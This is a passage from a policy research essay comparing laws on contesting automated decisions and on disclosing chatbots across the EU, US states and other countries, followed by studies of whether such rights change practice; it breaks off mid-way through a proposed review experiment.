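The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act at the same time, in a separate regulation that moved much faster. The Council gave its final approval in late June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the changes were in force by the end of July. Legislators had a reason to hurry because the high-risk rules would otherwise have started on 2 August. They have no such deadline for the GDPR changes.

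The rules that classify credit scoring and the other Annex III uses as high-risk now start 16 months later than planned, but legislators did not change the start date of Article 86. A rejected borrower could argue that Article 86 already applies because Annex III lists credit scoring. Her lender would reply that no listed system is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect. The lender seems to have the better argument, but no court has settled the question.

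The delay also postpones the AI Act's requirement that organisations tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Until that requirement takes effect with the other high-risk rules, someone could in theory have a right to an explanation without knowing that such a system was used.

Under the AI Act, many systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. Moving the start date to December 2027 probably enlarges that group, because a lender can install a scoring system before then, and the system may stay exempt for as long as its design remains largely unchanged.

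### AI laws in Colorado and Brazil

Colorado and Brazil have tried to establish similar rights through AI laws rather than data protection laws. Their attempts are a useful test of whether the right can spread without broader privacy legislation.

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024. It required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in areas such as lending, housing and employment. People who received an adverse decision would have been able to learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal. The governor signed the act but publicly expressed reservations about its effect on innovation. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature delayed it until the end of June 2026.

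In May 2026, Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 act, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care but seems to keep the core individual rights, including notice, an explanation of adverse decisions and some form of human review. Colorado has therefore enacted these rights twice, but no one has yet been able to use them. A count of enacted laws would show an advance in 2024 and perhaps no change since, so it would miss both the delay and the narrowing.

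Brazil's AI bill would strengthen the right. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 would give people affected by high-risk systems the right to get an explanation, contest decisions and have a human review them. For those systems, it would restore much of what the president vetoed in 2019. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee on it in 2025.

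The bill leaves room for exceptions, since it ties human review to the context, the level of risk and the state of technology. A bank could argue that no employee can usefully review a decision based on thousands of variables. If courts accepted this argument, the most complex systems would get the least human oversight.

### A separate demand or part of a package

The right to contest has mostly spread as part of data protection laws. The 1995 directive brought a rule on automated decisions to every EU member state, and several countries in Djeffal's survey used almost identical wording. Brazil, China and Kenya introduced their versions in their first comprehensive data protection laws. In these cases it is hard to know whether legislators wanted this particular right or just left it in.

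A better test is whether countries that already have a data protection law go back and add the right. The yearly rate at which they do so is

m(t) = a(t) / G(t−1),

where a(t) is the number of existing laws that gain the right in year t, and G(t−1) is the number that lacked it at the end of the previous year. If the right spread only as part of a package, m would be close to zero.

The value of m is clearly above zero. South Korea added the right 12 years after passing its main law. Quebec had a private-sector privacy law from the 1990s and added the right in 2021, but it was overhauling the whole law at the time, so its decision may also have been part of a package. California's privacy regulator wrote its rules under a mandate that voters approved in 2020, two years after the state's original privacy act. Japan and Singapore have both revised their laws since the GDPR without adding a general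 right to contest, and they belong in G. Nobody can estimate m reliably until someone records which laws have the right and when each gained it.

The additions are also evidence of which parts of the right legislators value. South Korea, Quebec and California all added a right to an explanation, but none added a general prohibition like the one in Article 22. Legislatures that adopt the right by choice seem to prefer rules that let companies automate decisions first and answer to individuals afterwards.

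Legislators who weaken the right have also kept a way to challenge individual decisions. Brazil removed the guaranteed human reviewer but kept the review, while the United Kingdom lifted most of the prohibition and kept the right to contest. The European Commission's proposal would also have left the right to contest in place. This may show support for individual remedies. It may also reflect their low cost to companies, since a bank that automates 100,000 decisions and receives 50 challenges can keep nearly all of its savings.

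## The record so far: knowing that one is talking to a machine

Machine-disclosure rules appeared forty years after France first restricted automated decisions, but in the United States they have spread much faster. In 2018 only California had one. By December 2026 at least 15 states had passed one, including nine that passed their first that year.

### From California's bot law to the wave of 2026

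California's 2018 law, in force since 2019, is narrow. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), it applies to commercial bots only if the person using one intends to mislead customers about its artificial identity to encourage a deal. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026) notes that it also covers bots that deceive people to influence an election. A shop whose chatbot never mentions being software could escape the law, because someone would have to prove that the shop intended to mislead customers. New Jersey's later law doesn't require proof of intent, but it covers only the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate.

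Utah's 2024 law, in its current form, requires an ordinary business to disclose its use of AI only if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. People in regulated occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk dealings, such as those involving health or financial services. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required disclosure unless the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonable person. MultiState describes this rule as general, while DLA Piper limits it to high-risk interactions, such as those about loans. The legislature replaced the act in 2026, before any court could decide which reading was correct.

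The EU also adopted Article 50 of its AI Act in 2024. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled, even though the EU postponed the high-risk rules (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*).

Five American states passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Four of the laws require disclosure that the chatbot is a machine. Maine's rule covers trade with consumers, Utah's covers mental health chatbots, and California's and New York's cover companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. New Hampshire's law instead prohibits operators from encouraging children towards sex, drugs, violence or self-harm.

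Many more states took up the subject in 2026. By March the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, and nearly all of them included a disclosure requirement. Democrats introduced 53% of the bills and Republicans 46%. The Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later listed about 126 bills in 37 states.

### Why the lists disagree

Lists of states with chatbot laws differ mainly because some cover only companion chatbots and others cover commercial ones. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an IAPP analysis, named 11 states in June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii's governor had not yet signed a twelfth law. By 1 September, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) could include Hawaii. All 12 laws require providers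 to tell users they are communicating with an AI system.

In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 14 states that passed "companion-chatbot or similar laws" in the first half of 2026, six fully controlled by Democrats and eight by Republicans. Tobey and colleagues list 12 states, ten of which legislated in 2026, and six of those ten are also Democratic. The four extra states in Babwah Brennen's count are therefore probably Republican states with "similar" laws, perhaps on mental health chatbots, as in Tennessee.

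The lists of 11 and 12 leave out Maine, New Jersey and Utah, whose rules cover ordinary commercial chatbots. Adding those three gives 15 states with some rule on telling people they are talking to a machine. The total could reach 19 if Babwah Brennen's extra laws also require disclosure. California and New York each passed another chatbot law in the autumn, but both were already on every list, so the count doesn't change.

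Most of these rules are not yet in force. Tobey and colleagues report that only the companion laws of New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect by September, with the other nine to follow in 2027. The law firm Wiley, in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, says Connecticut's law takes effect on 1 October 2026 instead. Counting the three commercial laws, a company could already break a rule of this kind in six or seven states in December 2026, depending on which date is right for Connecticut.

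Six states had passed a machine-disclosure rule by the end of 2025, counting Colorado's 2024 act. If nine of the other 44 followed in 2026, the hazard rate for that year was 20%. The rate for data protection laws was about 7% a year after 2020, half a century after the first one passed. The comparison favors the newer rule because American states share a language, a press and a set of national lobbyists, and because one year of rapid adoption is weak evidence about the next.

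### What counts as a chatbot

A disclosure rule protects people only if the law's definition covers the product they use. The Future of Privacy Forum found 11 frameworks for defining chatbots in the 2026 bills and three influential approaches to defining companions.

California's 2025 law, SB 243, defines the systems it covers by capability: they give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. New York's law defines them by behaviour, covering systems that remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, defines them by intent, meaning whether the developer designed or marketed the system to simulate companionship.

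The table applies these definitions to three invented products, leaving aside any exemptions.

| Product | Capability (California) | Behaviour (New York) | Intent (GUARD Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general assistant that remembers its users and will chat about anything, but never raises feelings itself | Probably covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| An app sold as a virtual girlfriend that forgets each conversation | Doubtful | Not covered | Covered |
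| A diary app that remembers entries and asks, unprompted, how the user is coping | Probably covered | Covered | Depends on evidence about its design |

A capability test is the hardest to avoid, but it can cover tutoring and wellness tools that hardly anyone treats as a friend. A company can avoid New York's test by switching off one feature. An intent test leaves out a product that people turn into a companion on their own, unless a regulator finds documents showing that the developer expected that use.

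Some states define the product much more broadly. According to Eichen and Leong, the laws of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation. Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut to that group.

Exemptions remove much of what the definitions cover. Every companion law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game. It isn't always clear where an exemption ends. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about returns is customer service, but it may also discuss a customer's divorce, and many bills don't say whether its primary purpose determines if it is exempt.

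### Four statutes compared

The four laws below have the same basic aim but differ on when a company must tell people they are talking to a machine and on who can sue if it does not.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Main exemptions | Can the person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine (2025) | A bot in trade or commerce that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human | Not specified | None for customer service | The law treats a violation as an unfair trade practice |
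| New York (2025) | Any AI companion | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | Customer service and other business uses | No; the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California (2025) | A companion chatbot that a reasonable person could take for a human; any companion chatbot if the user is a known minor | A notice, then reminders every three hours for known minors | Customer service and other business uses | Yes, after an "injury in fact" |
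| Washington (2026) | Any companion chatbot | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Customer service, productivity, education and in-game chat | Yes, under the consumer protection act |

Of these laws, only Maine's covers the rejected loan applicant who wrote to a lender's chatbot that had a human first name, because she could reasonably have thought she was writing to a person. The other three exempt the lender's chatbot as customer service, so in those states she would have to rely on general consumer law. DLA Piper notes that the federal ban on deceptive practices can require a company to disclose a chatbot, but only if the chatbot is unexpected and likely to affect the customer's choices about a product. The second condition may not be met here, because the lender had already refused her when she wrote.

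The last column also shows which of these rules are AI rights in the strict sense. New York's law creates a regulatory duty, while the users protected by California's law can enforce it themselves. Oregon's 2026 law goes further, with damages of $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), but a user must first show an "ascertainable loss". Someone who is merely embarrassed after chatting with an undisclosed bot probably has no loss that a court would recognise.

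### Why these laws passed so quickly

The deaths of several young users gave legislators a reason to act. Juliana Peralta, 13, died by suicide in 2023 after using chatbots made by Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer, 14, died in 2024 after a long relationship with one of that company's chatbots, and Adam Raine, 16, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Character.AI settled with the families of Peralta and Setzer in January 2026, and Raine's parents are suing OpenAI. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of 13 cases in March 2026. By September, NPR had found at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots (*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, 2026).

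These cases reached legislators directly. Peralta's mother, Cynthia Montoya, approached Colorado legislators about a law to make chatbots safer for minors. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's SB 243, told Tulfo and Liu that Raine's death had made the issue personal (*States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, 2026). Much of the content of the 2026 bills also came from the lawsuits. Families complained of designs that fostered emotional dependence, and many of the bills restrict them.

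State governments have since filed their own lawsuits. Kentucky sued Character.AI, and in June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight states sued OpenAI in October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

Disclosure also costs providers almost nothing, and it lets legislators take credit for protecting children. An expert quoted in the ABA Journal says that without federal laws, state politicians are free to pass targeted bills and enjoy some good publicity. Large companies have put up little opposition to disclosure itself. In Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, an account of similar bills from early 2026, the disputed provisions concern which products are exempt, whether users can sue and when a company should know that a user is a child.

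The two parties agree on disclosure, but Babwah Brennen found that Republican-backed bills are more likely to require strong age verification and parental oversight. In 2025 only two states, both Democratic, had passed companion chatbot laws, so Republican support is recent.

However, individual chatbot bills were not unusually likely to pass. Legislators introduced more than 100 companion bills by July 2026 and enacted 14, which is less than 14%. By comparison, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found that 15.5% of state bills on AI transparency and trust introduced in 2025 had passed by that October. Chatbot laws spread quickly because legislators introduced so many bills. With more than three bills per state, on average, many legislatures could let most of them fail and still enact a law that year.

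### Common shock or copying

A common shock seems to explain most of this timing. Capable chatbots and news of the deaths reached every state at about the same time, and legislators cited the deaths more than they cited one another. The variety of definitions also suggests that many drafters started from the problem rather than from a neighbouring state's text.

The details are harder to explain without copying, because a shock can lead legislatures to require reminders but doesn't explain why they would choose three hours. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares 11 states, all of which use that interval for at least some users. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island follow New York in requiring a reminder every three hours for all users. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon follow California in requiring it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington keep three hours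 for adults and shorten it to one for minors. Legislators had other options, since a South Carolina bill proposed reminders as often as every half hour. Studies of bill texts found little copying between states overall, but most text comparisons would miss a copied detail as short as a number.

NPR reports that the bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed California's SB 243. Governing reports that SB 243 became narrower as it moved through the legislature, until it lost the support of a national pediatricians' association and some online safety groups. States that copied the final statute also adopted the concessions California had made in bargaining with industry, whether or not their own legislators would have made them.

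Some of the resemblance may come from a shared source outside the legislatures. Transformer found that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho were structured much like Oregon's but added exceptions that favoured companies. Five of the six exempted chatbots within another service. Google publicly supported three of the bills, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's at a hearing. A trade group that includes Google said it had seen no model bill. Idaho and Hawaii later enacted their bills, while Arizona's governor vetoed the one there.

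The order of enactment is a poor guide to who copied whom. Orrick describes Idaho's law as closely following Nebraska's model, yet Idaho passed its bill in early April 2026, before Nebraska enacted its law on 14 April. Drafts evidently circulate between states before they become law. Campaigners' model laws make copying even harder to trace. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law written for three advocacy groups, reuses wording from enacted laws wherever possible, so a state that copies it may appear to have copied California.

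The shock probably explains why so many states legislated in 2026, and copying explains much of what they wrote. If so, the pace of legislation should slow once the lawsuits stop making news, but states that legislate later will probably still choose three hours.

### AI statutes outside the EU and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026, about six months before the EU's Article 50. Article 31 of the Korean act requires companies to tell users in advance if a product or service relies on generative or high-impact AI. Because the duty depends on the technology rather than on whether there is a conversation, it can apply to image generators as well as chatbots. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A large provider therefore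 faces a greater financial risk in New York, where it could owe more than that after two days.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is closer to Article 50 of the EU AI Act. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users can recognise them as AI. Article 50 also places the duty on providers, frames it as a design requirement and applies it to systems that interact directly with people. Vietnamese drafters are unlikely to have arrived at all three features independently. Article 50 creates only a duty, but Brazil's pending AI bill would create an AI right by entitling people to be told that they are interacting with an AI system.

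China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities. Providers would have to tell users that they are talking to AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The regulator had little reason to copy California, so the proposal is some evidence that worry about companion chatbots can lead governments to write similar rules independently.

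The rules seem to fall into two main families. The American companion laws concentrate on repeated reminders and children, while Europe imposes a single duty to inform, built into the product. Little in the American laws suggests that their drafters borrowed from Article 50. Siegmann and Anderljung warned in 2022 that California might deserve the credit for such laws. That seems right within the United States, but less so in Asia.

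### Federal efforts to override state laws

In 2025 Republican senators tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Padilla told Axios that he could not think of a "more irresponsible or stupid thing to do" (*California AI bill advances as moratorium looms*, 2025). The Senate eventually rejected the moratorium. That December President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

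The order listed child safety among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states. Babwah Brennen suggests that this exception helped steer legislators towards chatbots. From January to July 2026, 29 states passed AI laws, compared with 39 in the same period of 2025, so federal pressure may have discouraged some states. But the states that held back did not differ clearly from the rest in party control or in how much broadband money they stood to lose. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which had offered something closer to a right to contest, nearly disappeared. Federal pressure may therefore have helped the right to know that one is talking to a machine at the expense of the right to contest.

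Bills in Congress could have more effect than an executive order. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would block some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A rule about what a chatbot tells its users concerns the use of a model, so it would probably survive. A Senate draft from September looks like a bigger threat to the states because it would override their AI laws in exchange for a federal duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

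Congress could also require disclosure nationwide. The GUARD Act would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate had not yet voted on it in June. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's law, would prefer a national rule but told Tulfo and Liu she feared one that would weaken her state's law. A forecast that counts only state laws would miss the possibility that Congress extends disclosure to all 50 states or voids most of the state rules.

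### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that requiring recurring disclosures raises questions about compelled speech. Courts have already blocked many state laws on children's online safety. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) treats the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill on parental controls, as an early test of whether Congress can do better.

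Defenders of disclosure can point to *Zauderer v Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The US Supreme Court held there that states may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and is not unduly burdensome. The statement "You are talking to an AI" is purely factual and takes a second to read.

That defence works better for some rules than for others. In *NIFLA v Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres announce that they were unlicensed, partly because the state had no evidence that women did not already know. A company could make the same argument about companion chatbots, since a person who downloads an app to design an AI boyfriend already knows that he is an AI. Maine's rule avoids this problem by applying only where a reasonable consumer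 could be misled. New York's is more open to the challenge because it requires disclosure to every user, every three hours.

States can reply that the reminders have a different purpose. DLA Piper observes that companion laws stem less from concern about commercial deception than about other harms, such as those to vulnerable users. A teenager may know that a character is software and still come to depend on it. But a court that accepted this purpose would presumably ask whether reminders reduce dependence, and answering that would require studies of users' behaviour. The court might also decide that a conversation with a fictional character is not advertising, in which case the state could not count on the lenient standard in *Zauderer*.

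Newer laws are more open to legal challenge because they restrict what a chatbot can say. From 1 January 2027, New York will prohibit companion chatbots from suggesting to anyone under 18 that they are real people or have emotions or opinions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it is hard to see "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old that *Hamlet* is better than *Macbeth* has arguably expressed an opinion. If a court struck down that clause, New York's older rule would still require the chatbot to identify itself as a machine.

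## Studies of whether adopted rights change practice

A country can adopt a right and leave its people no better protected. Suppose that software wrongly refuses 10,000 loan applications a year in a country that has just adopted a right to contest. The number of refusals that lenders correct because someone contested them is

K = W × c × u × r,

where W is the number of wrong refusals, c is the share that the law covers, u is the share of covered applicants who use the right, and r is the share of their challenges that succeed. With invented values of 60%, 2% and 50%, lenders would correct 60 of the 10,000 errors. Extending the law to every refusal would raise that to 100, while persuading 10% of covered applicants to complain would raise it to 300.

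A forecast of adoption therefore covers only the start of this chain. The formula also leaves out prevention. A lender that expects challenges may check its data more carefully and make fewer errors.

### Rights that organisations exercise

Versteeg's thesis examined why countries adopt rights, and she later worked with the legal scholar Adam Chilton on whether adopting them changes practice. Simply comparing countries with and without a right would be misleading. A government that already tolerates unions is more likely to put a right to unionise in its constitution, so unions would be freer in countries with that right even if it had no effect.

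Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, dealt with this by matching countries on their likelihood of adopting a right. Researchers using this method estimate the probability that a country has the right, based on its characteristics. They pair each country that has the right with one that lacks it but was about equally likely to adopt it, and average the differences in practice across the pairs. If two countries each had a 40% chance of adopting a right to unionise and only one did, the other shows roughly what would have happened in the first country without the right. A country with a 99% chance is hard to match because almost every country like it also has the right.

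The 2016 article tested six political rights and separated those that people exercise through organisations from those they exercise alone. The researchers' 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, extended the work with data on 194 countries from 1946 to 2016 and case studies in countries including Russia, Myanmar and Tunisia. *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, by Chilton and Versteeg, reports that the rights to unionise, to form political parties and to practise a religion are associated with better outcomes, but that free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture and the rights to education and healthcare are not.

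*How Constitutional Rights Matter* argues that a union or a church has members, money and a strong interest in defending the right it depends on, while a torture victim often has no such group to turn to. Even organised groups may fail against a determined government, so the book describes the rights they defend as "speed bumps" that slow repression.

The line between the two kinds of right is debatable. Newspapers are organisations that depend on free speech, and teachers' unions campaign for education, yet neither right is associated with better practice. A defender of the theory could answer that a newspaper can survive censorship by printing uncontroversial news, whereas a banned party can't survive as a party. A harder objection to answer is that strong unions may be the reason a country both has a right to unionise and treats unions well. Matching removes this problem only if researchers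 can measure how strong the unions were before the right was adopted.

Both AI rights look like the kind that fails, because the people who use them act alone. A rejected loan applicant has probably never met anyone else whom the same software turned down. But Chilton and Versteeg studied rights against governments, which control the police and often influence the courts. A bank that ignores an applicant's request has no such power, and the state may be willing to fine it. Data protection law also creates a regulator to enforce it, although the regulator, unlike a union, depends on the government for its budget.

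Collective complaints could narrow the gap. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit group to complain or sue for them, and the drivers in the Dutch case against Uber complained through such a group. Consumer associations may also be able to bring collective lawsuits over breaches of the machine-disclosure rule, because the EU has added the AI Act to the laws they can enforce this way.

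This would help most with faults that affect many people. If a scoring model undervalues income from part-time work, one successful case could change the result for thousands of applicants. A consumer group has less reason to take up an individual error, such as a wrong address in one woman's file.

The GDPR lets each member state decide whether groups may act without an individual's authorisation. Researchers could therefore compare countries that have the same right and legal text but different rules on who can enforce the right. If the theory is right, companies should respond better to individuals in countries where groups can act without authorisation.

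### Environmental rights and environmental results

Environmental rights have the longest record of research on their effects. In one analysis, economists used the 2012 Environmental Performance Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on 22 indicators. Ecosystem measures, including forest loss and overfishing, make up 70% of the score, and environmental health measures, including child mortality and access to sanitation, make up the rest. The index used data from 2000 to 2010, so the economists recorded which constitutions had an environmental right by 1999 to ensure that the right came before the outcomes.

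They first ran an ordinary regression that controlled for factors including income, population density and the rule of law. They then used instrumental variables, which are factors that make adoption more likely but should have no other connection with the environment. The three instruments were the number of constitutions that already had such a right when a country wrote its own, the number of other social and economic rights in the constitution, and the age of the constitution or the clause.

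The table gives the estimated difference, in index points, between countries with and without the right. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Outcome | Ordinary regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 2.7 (1.8) | 6.8 (2.4) |
| Whole index, adjusted for region | 1.4 (2.1) | 6.0 (2.8) |
| Ecosystems | 3.8 (2.8) | 9.1 (3.2) |
| Ecosystems, adjusted for region | 2.9 (3.0) | 8.9 (3.8) |
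| Environmental health | No clear effect | No clear effect |

An effect of 6.8 points would be large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. But the ordinary regression on the same 71 countries can't rule out an effect of zero, so the conclusion depends on the instruments.

Correcting for which countries choose to adopt the right more than doubled the ordinary regression's estimate of its effect. If the main problem were the usual worry, that greener countries are more likely to adopt the right, the correction should have made the estimate smaller. Perhaps countries with poor environmental records were more likely to adopt it. *The Case for Environmental Human Rights* gives some support for this. It cites Gellers's finding that countries with worse records on civil liberties were more likely to adopt the right, and quotes Jeffords and Gellers as saying that some countries without the right often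 perform better.

The other possibility is that the instruments are flawed. A government that writes many social rights into its constitution may also spend more on the environment, so the number of those rights could be linked to the result through that spending. The economists conceded that a constitution's age might be a poor instrument, because a young country has had less time to develop environmental policies. The three instruments passed their statistical tests, but such tests can miss a bias that all the instruments share. So although a positive association is fairly credible, an effect of six or seven points is not.

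Later studies have mostly found a relationship in the same direction. Jeffords found a positive one using a different measure, the Sustainable Development Index, and a model that lets the effect vary between countries, according to Indiana University of Pennsylvania's *Economist Jeffords Publishes Article in Ecological Economics* (2021). But he warned the BBC that it is hard to tell whether the rights bring the benefits or greener countries adopt them, according to the university's *Research by Economist Jeffords Featured in BBC Article* (2021).

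David Boyd was more confident in testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said that falls in emissions of nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide were correlated, to a statistically significant degree, with when the right was recognised. Timing is better evidence than a comparison at a single date. But European governments also signed treaties against acid rain in the 1980s, and many countries wrote new constitutions soon afterwards, so emissions could have fallen at about the same time without the right.

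The results for people's health are weaker than those for ecosystems. *Environmental Rights in the Asia Pacific Region* reports that countries with environmental rights had strong improvements in ecosystems but slight falls in measures of environmental health, though its authors call the results preliminary. Child mortality and sanitation depend heavily on poverty, which may hide a small effect. Even so, the weaker health results are awkward for supporters of an individual right, because health measures reflect benefits to individuals more directly than ecosystem measures do.

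Procedural rights may be easier to deliver. Gellers and Jeffords (2015), in *Procedural Environmental Rights and Environmental Justice*, examined rights such as access to environmental information and found the clearest benefits in access to information itself. Similarly, a company can satisfy the right to an explanation of an automated decision by providing the explanation, whereas clean air requires many people to change what they do.

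None of these regressions accounts for ordinary environmental statutes. Jeffords and Gellers warned that this omission could mean "making something from nothing", since a country may have clean rivers because of a water act that has no connection with its constitution. But controlling for statutes could understate the effect of the constitutional right. If parliament passed the water act because of that right, the estimate would leave out the right's effect through the act.

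Court orders offer a more direct test, with discouraging results. A decade after an ambitious order to clean up Manila Bay, the water was still heavily polluted. So was Argentina's Matanza-Riachuelo river after a similar ruling. Pollution on that scale takes decades and large amounts of public money to remove, whereas a bank can correct one loan decision in an afternoon. These cases are a better guide to rulings that require a whole industry to change, such as an order to rebuild a biased scoring model.

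In *Why Constitutional Environmental Rights Don't Matter*, Ziaja (2026) looked for effects inside the agencies that issue permits and enforce the rules. She interviewed current and former managers of water and other natural resources in Hawaii and Montana, which have had environmental rights for decades. The managers generally thought that the right was unimportant and that budgets, staffing, politics and their own values mattered more. Officials in Hawaii did give weight to the public trust doctrine, which makes the state a trustee of natural resources, and to Native Hawaiian cultural rights. Ziaja attributes this partly to mandatory training.

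Agencies in Pennsylvania and New York declined to take part, so the study omits the state where judges have enforced the right most forcefully. Its finding about training is still useful for the right to contest, because a bank employee who has never heard of that right will probably treat an applicant's letter as an ordinary complaint.

Rabinowitz (2025), in *Environmental Provisions in Constitutions (EPICs) to Citizenship Action*, interviewed 33 young climate activists in Norway and found that most had learned about the country's constitutional environmental right through environmental groups, and that schools rarely connected climate change with rights. In a separate analysis of 81,069 students in 22 countries, those in countries with an environmental right reported more chances to learn about the environment and supported environmental citizenship more strongly. With only 22 countries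 and one year of data, these differences could easily reflect national culture.

Rights that a country accepts in a trade deal may change practice less than rights it chooses. Economists who studied labour and civil rights clauses in trade agreements found no evidence that they improved the intended outcomes. Results for environmental clauses were mixed.

### How organisations answer requests for data

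Researchers can test whether data protection rights work in practice by exercising them. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, posed as ordinary users and asked the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany for the data they held. They did this three times between 2015 and 2019, before and after the GDPR began to apply. Depending on the round, vendors fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, and about a fifth to a quarter of vendors could not be reached or never replied. Some replies were misleading. Vendors' performance declined between the GDPR's start date and the last round, which suggests that companies prepared for the new law and then reduced their efforts.

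For *Collectively Exercising the Right of Access* (2018), Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten had volunteers in the Netherlands send organisations more than a hundred requests for their personal data and share the answers. Organisations often broke the law, and the volunteers did not find the answers an effective way to learn how their data was used. The answers became more useful when the volunteers compared them. Someone who receives two pages from an insurer can't tell whether that is everything, but can see that something is missing if another customer received twenty. This fits Chilton and Versteeg's theory, although volunteers working with researchers are hardly typical customers.

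Asking for data is easier than contesting a decision, because the company only has to search its files and loses no money by answering honestly. If many companies fail to handle data requests properly, the right to contest a decision probably works even less well.

No one appears to have published a count of how often people invoke the right to contest. Article 22 long went unused in the courts, which suggests that the number is low, but most challenges would never reach a court. Regulators could find out by requiring large lenders to report how many automated refusals they issue, how many people contest them and how many they reverse. Such a rule is workable, since California already requires the largest companies to publish figures on requests to see and delete data.

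An experiment could show how much organisations matter. Researchers would recruit several hundred people whom software had recently refused credit and help all of them write a challenge. A randomly chosen half would send it through a consumer association, and the rest would send it themselves. Comparing how often refusals were reversed in each group would test the theory directly.

### Whether human reviewers correct machines

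The value of human review depends on whether reviewers notice errors. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be rearrested before trial. Participants who saw a risk assessment program's prediction did better than those who didn't, but worse than the program alone, so their changes to its predictions made them worse on average. They were also poor judges of when the program was accurate, and it raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

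Professionals did better when a real system malfunctioned. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

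The difference is plausible because the hotline staff had experience and information beyond the score. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history, while the online participants had a short description of a stranger. A bank reviewer who sees only the score and the application form is more like the online participants, which is a reason to care what information the law makes lenders give reviewers.

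Neither study tested the right to contest. In both, people used the software's advice when making an initial decision, whereas a reviewer under Article 22 looks at a finished decision after the applicant has objected to it. The objection might help the reviewer find the error, but the reviewer works for the company that made the decision and may not want to admit a mistake.

An experiment on this would need to measure two rates:

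- r = Pr(reviewer reverses | refusal was wrong)
- f = Pr(reviewer reverses | refusal was right)

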